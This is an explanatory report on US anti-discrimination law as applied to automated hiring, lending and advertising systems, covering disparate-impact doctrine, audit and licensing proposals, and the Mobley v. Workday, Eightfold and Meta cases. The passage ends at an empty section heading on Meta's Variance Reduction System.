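# Algorithmic discrimination: the limits of suing after the harm and the rules meant to prevent it

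## Liability after harm and regulation before it

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats a protected group worse than other people, or gives it worse results, without adequate justification. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers use automated systems to sort job applicants, lenders use them to decide who can borrow and at what price, landlords use them to screen tenants, and advertising platforms use them to choose who sees ads for jobs and housing. In the United States, most of the law on such decisions is older than the systems. Congress banned discrimination in employment in 1964, in housing in 1968 and in credit in 1974, and the bans apply whether or not the decision-maker uses a statistical model.

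Those statutes rely mainly on retrospective liability, meaning legal responsibility imposed after harm through a lawsuit or an enforcement action. As the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* points out, a drug company has to test its product thoroughly before selling it, but no regulator reviews hiring practices in advance. Somebody first has to lose a job, a loan or a home, and then that person or an agency has to find the discrimination and prove it. Automated systems make both tasks harder, and legislators have responded with ex ante rules, which impose duties before harm occurs, usually before or during a system's use.

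### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire or to dismiss anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 2008). Treating someone worse because of a protected trait is called disparate treatment, which in US law means intentional discrimination. Employers seldom state their motives, so courts follow a set procedure in cases that rest on circumstantial evidence. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and then kept the post open or gave it to someone outside the group. The employer then offers a legitimate reason, and she has to prove that it is a pretext.

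Discriminatory intent is hard to find in software. The developer (the organisation that makes a system) rarely sets out to discriminate, and one that did could use postcodes, schools and shopping records as substitutes for race or sex. Most reported cases of discrimination by machine learning have been unintentional. Much therefore depends on the other theory, disparate impact, which does not require the plaintiff to prove intent. It applies when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks an adequate justification.

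The theory of disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day Title VII took effect, and it also required a diploma. According to *The Roots of Disparate Impact*, these requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones and had no significant relation to success in the job. The Court found a violation of Title VII. Employers could still use tests, but the tests had to measure people for the job. The 1964 Act had not itself provided for such a claim, as Spiropoulos notes in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, but the Court held that the Act authorised it, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. It remains there, although the Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the doctrine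 in its present form exceeds federal power (Morenoff 2026).

A disparate-impact case has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts at each. The plaintiff must first show a sufficient difference in selection rates between groups and tie it to a specific practice of the employer. The employer can then defend the practice as job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer has refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Housing and credit law have versions of the doctrine too. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, prohibits only intentional discrimination.

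### A hiring screen in numbers

Suppose a company uses software to score 1,000 job applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the software passes 400 of the men and 300 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

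Since 1978, federal enforcement agencies have assessed such figures using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for the kind of disparity that starts a case. The screen passed 300 women, 20 fewer than it needed to reach that ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, discussed how these rules may apply to AI selection tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023). The four-fifths rule is guidance that courts do not have to follow.

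A ratio of 0.75 means that women passed at three-quarters of the men's rate. With groups this large, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the software passed both sexes at the same 35% rate, a gap of ten percentage points or more would occur by chance about three times in a million. But the ratio alone cannot rule out chance, because it does not reflect the size of the groups. If the company had screened 20 men and 20 women and passed eight men and six women, the ratio would also be 0.75, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

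Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 40% of a million men and 39.8% of a million women pass a screen, the difference is statistically significant even though the impact ratio is 0.995. For this reason, *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts replace fixed significance tests with a judgment about whether a correlation is reasonably meaningful. The federal rule already allows some of this judgment, since a difference smaller than one-fifth can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. This flexibility is justified because a screen that passes 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, yet rejects women four times as often as men.

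The ratio also does not show why fewer women passed. The software may mark applicants down for gaps in employment, or the women who applied may have had less of some experience the job requires. If women had passed at the same rate as men, another 100 would have got through, but the totals do not show which of the 700 rejected women they were. The ratio does not settle whether the company broke the law either, because it is used only in the first step. If the company shows that high scorers go on to sell more, a plaintiff would need something like a retrained version of the model that picks equally good sellers and passes 380 men and 340 women, a ratio of 0.89. She would also have to show that the company had refused to use it.

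### When accurate prediction is a defence

The second step may be far easier for a statistical model than it was for Duke Power's tests. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that a model can satisfy business necessity by predicting well, even when the outcome it predicts is the result of past discrimination. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already presented this reasoning to the EEOC.

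Algorithmic discrimination can start before anyone uses the data, when an employer decides how to measure a "good" employee. It might choose sales or length of service, and each definition may favour different groups. The developer then trains a model on records of past employees and treats those records as accurate. If managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, or gave disabled workers lower marks for equal work, the model will reproduce the pattern. Some groups may also be scarce in the records. Where few older people held a job, the model will mostly reflect the traits of the successful younger ones.

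Under federal guidelines, an employer sued over a selection procedure can justify it with data showing that its results correlate significantly with important elements of job performance. Predictive models are built to find such correlations. The employer may also check the model against the same biased records it learned from. For example, if supervisors have always underrated women, a model trained on their ratings will score women lower, the scores will match the ratings, and the model will do well on standard tests of validity. The error is hard to demonstrate without an unbiased record for comparison.

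Barocas and Selbst separated models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". A model built on faulty data is not good enough. In theory the third step deals with it, because the obvious alternative is to repair the model. In practice a plaintiff may be unable to say what went wrong, and an employer that bought the software from someone else can't repair it, so it is hard to accuse that employer of *refusing* a better version. A "too good" model is the harder case in principle. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon employees quit. The correlation was real, but because American cities are segregated by race, distance from work also predicts race fairly well. Evolv left the variable out. Other companies used it, and the doctrine doesn't clearly forbid this if staff turnover matters enough to the job.

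How far the argument holds depends on how strictly a court reads "necessity". Some courts require a manifest relationship between the trait and the job, and others a significant correlation. Barocas and Selbst accepted that an employer loses at once if the trait it predicts has little to do with the job, and that a strict test of necessity would catch the faulty models but nearly end the use of data mining in hiring. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar whose work *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* discusses, is more hopeful about the statute itself. She argues that Title VII, read closely, can reach these models, and that the problem is case law developed around written exams. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* would tie validity to the essential functions of the position, as identified by a proper job analysis. A model that merely reproduces supervisors' ratings would have more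 difficulty meeting that standard. The textbook chapter found little case law either way, so the argument is best read as a forecast of what courts would accept.

The defence may be weaker if a company knew that its tool produced a disparity. Amazon discovered in 2015 that a résumé screen it had built but not used was penalising women's applications. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues that a company that deployed such a tool knowing this could hardly plead that it had no alternative, since it could adjust the model. But companies have a reason not to test for disparities if finding one makes them easier to sue, which is one of the better arguments for making testing mandatory.

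### From a rejection to a judgment

All three steps require the plaintiff to have statistics, which are hard to get. The plaintiff must first learn that an algorithm played any part. American employers do not have to explain rejections to applicants. Federal law does require lenders to send a notice with reasons, but a phrase such as "insufficient income" satisfies it, however many variables the model combined. With advertising, the injured person may never have applied for anything. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (written around 2019) describes a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union took to the EEOC in 2018 over a Facebook tool that let employers advertise jobs such as roofing and driving to men only. The union's lawyer, who had trouble finding people to complain, said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

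Next, a rejected woman needs data on other applicants. The ratio of 0.75 comes from 2,000 outcomes, and she knows only her own. The employer or its software supplier holds the rest. A court can order the parties to exchange evidence before trial, but Katyal observes that companies treat many algorithms as proprietary, which makes them resistant to that process and to outside scrutiny generally.

Once a plaintiff has the data, she must still name the practice that caused the harm. This was simple when the practice was a written test, but it is unclear what she should identify when a model weighs hundreds of features at once. Hiring also often has several stages. If a job advertisement, a résumé screen and a video interview each have an impact ratio of 0.9, none looks alarming, but their combined ratio is 0.73. The Texas Labor Code's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* lets a court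 analyse a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated, and Title VII contains the same exception.

Employment law has traditionally placed liability on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people, rather than on the system's developer. Deployers dislike this because they usually lack the expertise to validate what they buy. Moving liability to the developer would encourage more careful testing, but a tool that tests well across many employers can still produce a disparity in one employer's pool of applicants. Litigants are now contesting this division of liability in court.

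The last obstacle is delay. An applicant has to file a complaint with the EEOC before she can sue, and an employee may also have to go through the firm's own grievance procedure. Lawsuits typically take several years, during which a career can suffer lasting damage. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* quotes figures from the scholar Katie Eyer showing that four of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion obtain any relief. The figures cover every kind of discrimination and leave out people who settle or drop their claims. They therefore understate how many people get something, but they give a fair idea of a plaintiff's chances when the employer will not settle. The government is also unlikely to step in. The EEOC filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in fiscal year 2026, according to a preliminary count by the employment law firm Littler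 (2026).

### Tools that act earlier

Ex ante rules are meant to remove some of these obstacles, and four tools recur in them. A bias audit measures a system's results by protected group and is usually done by someone other than the system's user. It supplies the selection rates that a rejected applicant cannot collect. In an impact assessment, the organisation that builds or uses a system describes the system's purpose, risks and safeguards in writing, which puts the organisation's choices on record before anyone has complained. Investigative power lets an authority compel documents, data or testimony, for example with a subpoena, without a victim having to come forward. A licence lets an authority withhold permission to build or use a system until the applicant meets its conditions.

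Regulating "before" harm can mean several things. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the stage that a rule governs from the stage at which somebody checks compliance. It divides a system's life into three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. An inspector can check compliance at the same stage the rule governs or a later one, but not an earlier one, since no one can examine a trained model before it exists. That leaves six workable combinations out of nine.

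| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check between training and use | Check once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and inputs | A licence whose holder must exclude certain data | A report, filed before deployment, showing that the developer excluded them | An inquiry into the inputs after a complaint of unfair results |
| The trained model | Impossible | A required report to the regulator explaining the model's weights | An inquiry into whether badly chosen parameters caused a disparity |
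| Results in use | Impossible | Impossible | An assessment of the real effect on different groups |

Disparate impact is a hybrid because a case starts with a disparity in real results, but much of the argument is then about the business justification, which means looking back at what the developer was trying to predict and why. In Gillis and colleagues' terms, courts use it after deployment to examine choices made at the middle stage.

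The paper's main interest is the middle stage, when a model has been trained but not yet deployed, because human judgment has no equivalent. A trained model can be written out in full and tested before the first interview, unlike a manager's way of choosing people. A regulator who tests it examines the firm's own conduct rather than later results, which also depend on luck. In the paper's example, a lender must choose between a risky and a cautious lending model before it knows how the economy will turn out. With no regulation, the lender always picks the risky model, and the regulator's expected benefit is 2 on the paper's scale. Heavy fines for bad outcomes lead the lender to always choose the cautious model, but the regulator's expected benefit stays at 2 and the lender's expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5. Inspecting the model before deployment raises the regulator's expected benefit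 to 2.75, minus the cost of the inspection.

The regulator can reach 2.75 more cheaply by waiting and inspecting the lender's choice of model only if things go badly. In the example this happens a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of inspection drops to a quarter, and the threat of it is enough to make the lender choose well. This would be a strong case for the traditional American approach of stepping in after harm if the regulator could see a bad outcome when it happens, at no cost, and punish it severely, as the example assumes. In hiring, lending and advertising, however, outsiders have trouble seeing the bad outcome. Where nobody outside the company can calculate the impact ratio, nothing triggers the later inspection, and the threat loses its force. An audit duty or an investigative power can provide that trigger even if the rest of the law stays as it is.

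### Rules about process and rules about results

Legislators have mostly chosen measurement. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 bills, 62 in the states and 13 in Congress, introduced between January 2022 and September 2024. The sample includes both enacted laws and failed bills, so it shows what legislators wanted more than what the law is. The survey sorts their methods into four types: banning a use of AI, regulating the process around it, restricting the input data, and testing the results.

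Process rules require a company to tell people that it uses AI, to hear appeals or to keep a human involved. They can help someone whose file contains a mistake. In the worked example, though, all 700 rejected women could receive a notice and a human review, and the software could still pass women at three-quarters of the men's rate. Rules about results, such as audits and impact tests, address the rate itself. Of the bills that focus on discrimination, 82% include such a rule, or 94% if bills that mainly set up commissions are excluded. Only two of the 75 bills restrict inputs. The rarity of these restrictions is probably wise, since a model with no access to race can infer it from other data, and its owner can then cite the missing variable as proof of innocence.

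The bills differ in what they require once a disparity has been measured. Many require only disclosure, sometimes to the public but more often to an agency or a state official. A Maryland law of 2024 requires notice to any group harmed by a high-risk system. One New Jersey bill would have barred lenders, insurers and healthcare providers from using a system that selects members of a protected group at a disproportionate rate. Others forbid discriminatory decisions without making clear whether the company must retire the whole system or only undo particular decisions. Some require an assessment but give little or no guidance on what should follow. These last bills lack a duty to remedy, which is a legal obligation to change, restrict or stop using a system once someone has found a problem.

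Such a duty carries its own legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. A mostly white group of firefighters sued and won. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was intentional discrimination unless the employer had a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. Kim and the Harvard Law Review chapter both read the ruling narrowly, as protecting people who have already taken a test and relied on it while leaving an employer free to design a fairer one for the next round. On that reading, a company with a ratio of 0.75 would run a serious risk if it replaced some of the 400 men with women, but a much smaller one if it retrained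 the software before the next vacancy. No court has settled how far that freedom extends.

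## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of a hiring tool

Derek Mobley sued Workday after more than 100 failed job applications. The employers that rejected him had used Workday's software to take in the applications, but he did not sue any of them. *Mobley v. Workday* began in a federal court in California in February 2023 and was the first case to broadly challenge the algorithms behind AI screening software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). After almost four years, the court has not reached the question of whether the software discriminates.

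### One applicant, more than 100 jobs

The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out Mobley's account. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and every application failed. He would follow a job ad on a site such as LinkedIn to a Workday page on the employer's website and upload a résumé that gave his college and his graduation year, 1995. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, on which he believed people with depression were likely to do worse. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements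 matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

A rejection at that hour suggests that nobody read the application, but it does not show what the software measured. Mobley had no score and no information about other applicants. He had also applied to so many employers that he had too few results from any one of them to show a pattern, but the rejections all came from employers that used Workday.

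Mobley's first complaint alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in January 2024. Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mix of the two, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reported. Lin also found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). This requirement was hard for a rejected applicant to meet, because a plaintiff usually gets the other side's records only after his complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Lin gave him a month to amend his complaint.

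The second complaint listed particular jobs, Mobley's qualifications for them and the times of the rejections. In July 2024 Lin allowed its disparate-impact claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin thought Mobley's case was more compelling than one in which a single employer rejected 100 qualified applicants like him, because his rejections came from many employers and industries. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew how its tools affected protected groups, but knowing about a disparity does not legally amount to intending it. He can ask to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's records.

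The ruling relied a good deal on Mobley's long run of rejections, and later figures give some idea of how much such a run can prove. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances vary, and someone whose applications succeed 2% of the time, for whatever reason, has a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. There must be many such people among those who sent the 356 million applications. Mobley's record was a fair reason to let him look for evidence, but it would prove very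 little by itself at trial.

### How a supplier can count as an employer

Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act all forbid discrimination by an "employer" or an "employment agency". The jobs Mobley sought were at other companies, which he alleged had left the first round of screening to Workday's software. Workday argued that the statutes did not apply to it because a software vendor was neither an employer nor an employment agency.

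Lin relied on the definition of "employer" in all three statutes, which includes "any agent" of an employer. Since the 1980s, federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that an outside firm can be liable in its own right as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. In *Spirt*, a 1982 case, an administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables, and its calculations gave men more than women. The court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it.

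Deciding whom to reject is a traditional function of employers. The remaining factual question was whether Workday's customers had delegated that function to it. Mobley alleged that they had, and Lin found this plausible. Workday advertised on its website that it could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and the rejections in the middle of the night fitted that description. On those alleged facts, Workday was its customers' agent and therefore an "employer" under all three statutes, although it would never have employed Mobley.

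The agent's use of software did not change the analysis. The earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, and Lin saw nothing in the statutes to distinguish a program from a person reviewing résumés. If the law made that distinction, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a system that paid women less. Most software companies still fall outside this theory. If an employer sorts its staff by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the choice. Nor does an email provider take part in a rejection by delivering it.

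At the hearing, Lin had tested Workday's position by supposing that a vendor deliberately built a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who bought it didn't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor were outside the statutes too, nobody would be liable for a deliberate scheme to exclude Black graduates. Lin said agent liability exists to close this gap.

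The hypothetical is persuasive, but it concerns intent, and she dismissed the intent claims. The gap in the law is smaller for disparate impact, since an employer can be liable for a biased tool without knowing that it is biased. The reasons for suing the supplier are then mostly practical. An applicant rejected once by each of 100 companies would otherwise need 100 lawsuits, each starting from a single rejection. A judgment against the supplier could also change the tool for all its customers at once, and Mobley has asked for a court order as well as damages.

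Workday had two main objections to the theory. First, it argued that the word "agent" made employers liable for what their agents do, but did not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Second, it argued that if agents were liable, the separate term "employment agency" would be redundant. Lin ruled that Workday had raised these points too late, and also rejected them on their merits. The 1993 decision protected individuals with limited resources who worked under their employer's close control, a description that did not fit Workday. The statutes define employment agencies as businesses that find workers for employers or, in two of the three, jobs for workers. Mobley had found the posts himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied, so his alternative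 claim that Workday was an employment agency failed. This also showed that "agent" and "employment agency" cover different businesses.

The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley before it changed its position on disparate impact. But the ruling is one trial judge's decision about what a plaintiff may allege, so it does not bind other courts. The Ninth Circuit had not addressed outside agents when Lin ruled.

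### One policy or thousands of employers

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to let other applicants join his age claim. Age cases use collective actions, which each person has to opt into, whereas members of a class action for damages are normally included unless they opt out. The people in a collective must be "similarly situated", and courts in California usually examine this twice. At the first stage the plaintiff needs little more than plausible allegations that one policy affected everyone, and if he succeeds, the only result is a notice to possible members. After the exchange of evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to examine the question more closely and break up the collective.

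Mobley's proposed collective was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that nobody fitted this description because it did not recommend anyone. Lin quoted Workday's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She did not see how this differed from a recommendation. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treated the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy.

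Lin's reasoning was based on the first step of a disparate-impact case. If the practice at issue is Workday's scoring system, every member relies on the same evidence about how it works and how it treats older people, so their claims succeed or fail together on that issue. Members may differ in their qualifications, how often they applied and how much weight employers gave the scores, but the injury Lin had in mind came earlier, when the software allegedly made them all compete on unequal terms.

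Workday (2025) had opposed this in a brief. It argued that its customers all buy the same product, as they would buy Microsoft Word, but each can switch features on or off and ignore the results. Some employers read every application. Others sort applicants into groups and reject a group by mass email, or consider only people recommended by someone they know. An employer can also set the software to reject anyone who says they will not relocate, which would explain an instant rejection without any AI. Workday therefore argued that rejections result from employers' choices and that there is no Workday policy to challenge.

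Both arguments have merit because they concern different stages of the same process. Suppose the tool rates 40% of applicants under 40 as "strong" and 30% of those aged 40 or over. An employer that interviews only "strong" candidates has an impact ratio of 0.75 for the older group. If another 30% of the younger applicants and 35% of the older ones are rated "good", an employer that interviews everyone in the top two categories has a ratio of 0.93. An employer that never looks at the ratings gets no disparity from them. The bias in the scores is common to all three employers and could be proved once, but whether it kept anyone from getting a job depends on how each employer used the scores. Lin's approach suits the opening stage, where the question is whether to tell people about the lawsuit, but it will be harder to sustain when the court has to decide who was harmed.

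Workday also objected to the size of the collective, which it put at hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that an accusation of widespread discrimination was no reason not to notify the people affected. She applied a low standard, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) pointed out, and made no finding that the software disadvantages older applicants.

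### Finding out who was scored

The court then had to find the members. An applicant may remember which companies she applied to, but she cannot know which of them had switched on an AI feature. Workday knew which ones had, but it did not want to publish its customer list. The employers had the applications, and Workday said it held no data on applicants.

*Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, outlined a way around the problem. An applicant would fill in an online form listing every employer she had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An independent administrator would check the names against a confidential list of customers that had enabled AI features. If one matched, she could join the case, provided she accepted that the employer would learn her name. The parties would then ask each employer what the software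 had reported about her, and at the final stage the plaintiffs would have to prove that the software had not recommended her. The plaintiffs would pay to advertise the notice on social media, and Workday's platform would not carry it.

An applicant might well hesitate, because she had to tell a possible employer that she was joining a discrimination suit to find out whether she had been marked down by a machine.

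The parties also argued about which tools the case covered. In July 2025 Lin included the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, and postponed ruling on Workday's objection that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. She approved the plan for notices in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The deadline for joining was in March 2026. More than 15,000 people have opted in, a tiny fraction of the group Workday had described.

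### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued, in January 2026, that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. This argument could have ended the age claim. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had already reached the same conclusion. Workday added that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. It also argued that a 2017 California ruling in applicants' favour was no longer valid after a recent Supreme Court decision that stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

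Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She wrote that the Supreme Court had discounted similar arguments from failed bills and that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference. Judges could also still treat as persuasive the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants. But courts still disagree, and if the Ninth Circuit sided with the Seventh and Eleventh, this part of the case would fail no matter how biased the software turned out to be.

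In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the claims under California law and the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not explained how the software could have put such an applicant at a disadvantage. Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed a new version of the complaint, alleging that the tools used signs that often go with illness, such as gaps in employment and medical leave. On June 22 Lin let the disability claim proceed. She also allowed the California claims, including those of people who lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs in other states and countries, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it, Claims Journal reported.

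The California ruling may matter beyond this case because many software suppliers have their headquarters in the state. Applicants across the country could sue them under California law even if federal protection weakened.

### The evidence so far

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the classes and one asking her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which give only Workday's side. Workday says that for the great majority of the 15,000 people who opted in, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

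If that description is right, it is a serious weakness. Opt-in plaintiffs can state their own ages, but showing a disparity also requires the selection rate for younger people. The plaintiffs may be able to fill part of this gap by estimating ages from résumés. Mobley's case rests partly on the idea that software can guess his age from his graduation year, 1995, and an expert with access to the same résumés could do the same for other applicants. But the estimates would be rough, and many people leave the year out.

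Workday also points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe applying to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Employers in both groups rejected them or did not respond. This undercuts the assumption that a string of rejections is a sign of AI at work, but it does not show that the AI is fair. More than nine in ten applications through Workday end without an offer anyway, and a moderate bias would not be visible in individual stories. Comparing the two groups of employers could help either side. If older applicants reach the interview stage less often than younger ones where the feature is on, but not where it is off, that would be better evidence of causation than anything now on record. Making that comparison would require applicants' ages.

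Even so, the lawsuit has revealed information that no rejected applicant could have obtained alone. Workday has had to explain under court procedures how its matching feature works and which customers turned it on. In its November filings, it added that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. Published audits of hiring tools usually consist of selection rates and impact ratios, and don't show how individual employers configured the tool or what happened to particular people. A court can order the supplier and its customers to produce that information, along with internal test results. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, and that its tools look only at qualifications and not at race, age or disability. The statement about inputs is of limited help in a disparate-impact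 case, but the test results would bear directly on whether the tools harm protected groups, and a plaintiff, unlike a member of the public, can demand to see them.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, just over four years after the complaint. No court has decided any step of the familiar three-step test: whether Workday's tools produce an unlawful disparity, whether they validly measure fitness for the jobs, or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Nor has any court found that Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent. Workday maintains that recruiters made every decision and that agency has to be decided job by job. No judge has ordered Workday to change anything. Applicants still send their résumés through the platform, and those who opted in to the lawsuit have received nothing from it so far.

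### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Another California case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns the information used to assess applicants. The applicants allege that Eightfold, which also supplies hiring software, used AI to build reports on them without their knowledge or consent. They say it gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success". HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

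The plaintiffs rely on credit-reporting law. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for credit scores, also covers reports that employers buy about job applicants, such as background checks. An employer must tell the applicant and get her written permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute any errors. If an AI ranking is a report of this kind, applicants have a right to see it. They would not need statistics on anyone else or have to belong to a protected group.

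Eightfold's liability therefore depends on whether scoring applicants for an employer is the same sort of business as selling background checks. The comparison is strongest when the company collects information about applicants from outside sources, as the plaintiffs say Eightfold did. It is weaker when a tool only compares the résumé an applicant submitted with the job posting, which is how Workday describes its matching feature.

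Winning would not oblige anyone to make the scores fairer, since a supplier could disclose every ranking, correct every factual error and still rank older people lower. One person's score also doesn't reveal a disparity, just as one rejection doesn't, but people can compare scores once they have them. If employers had been required to hand over the ratings from Workday's software, each of the 15,000 people in Mobley's collective could have shown at the outset whether the software had scored them, and the court would not have needed an administrator with a confidential list to begin finding out.

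## Meta and SafeRent: settlements that changed the system

Lawsuits over housing have led two companies to change their software, although no judge has ordered Workday to change its own. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed to stop scoring many applicants who use housing vouchers. These cases are the strongest evidence that suing after the harm can change a system as well as punish or compensate. Both ended in settlements, so no court decided whether either system was unlawful.

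### The case against Meta

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started the Meta case, so it didn't depend on a house-hunter finding out that she hadn't been shown an ad. A HUD official filed an administrative complaint in August 2018, and HUD charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court hear the charge, which passed the case to the Justice Department. The two sides then postponed the deadline for suing while they negotiated, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement together on June 21, 2022.

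It was the Justice Department's first case over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to choose who could see a housing ad by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. It said Meta's Lookalike Audience tool took a group supplied by the advertiser, such as its existing customers, and found other users who resembled them, based partly on protected traits. It also said that once an advertiser had chosen an audience, Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide which of those people would receive the ad. The department called this disparate treatment because Meta had deliberately classified users and designed algorithms around the classifications. It also alleged disparate impact. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

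The claim about delivery was the hardest to resolve, because a landlord who targeted everyone in a city could still reach a skewed audience. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed ads for homes in mostly Black postcodes to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white postcodes to white users.

Meta had already settled a private lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, in 2019. Under that settlement, it removed targeting options that described protected groups and modified its Lookalike tool, renaming it Special Ad Audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that outside researchers later found the modified tool still produced biased audiences. Changing the inputs had not been enough, so the government's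 settlement also regulated results.

Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022, keep its limits on targeting options, and give the government 30 days to object to any new options. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and the agreement gave nothing to users who had missed ads. The main term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct the delivery of housing ads. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets for the VRS, or the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its lawsuit. They reached agreement in January 2023, after a short extension.

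### How the Variance Reduction System works

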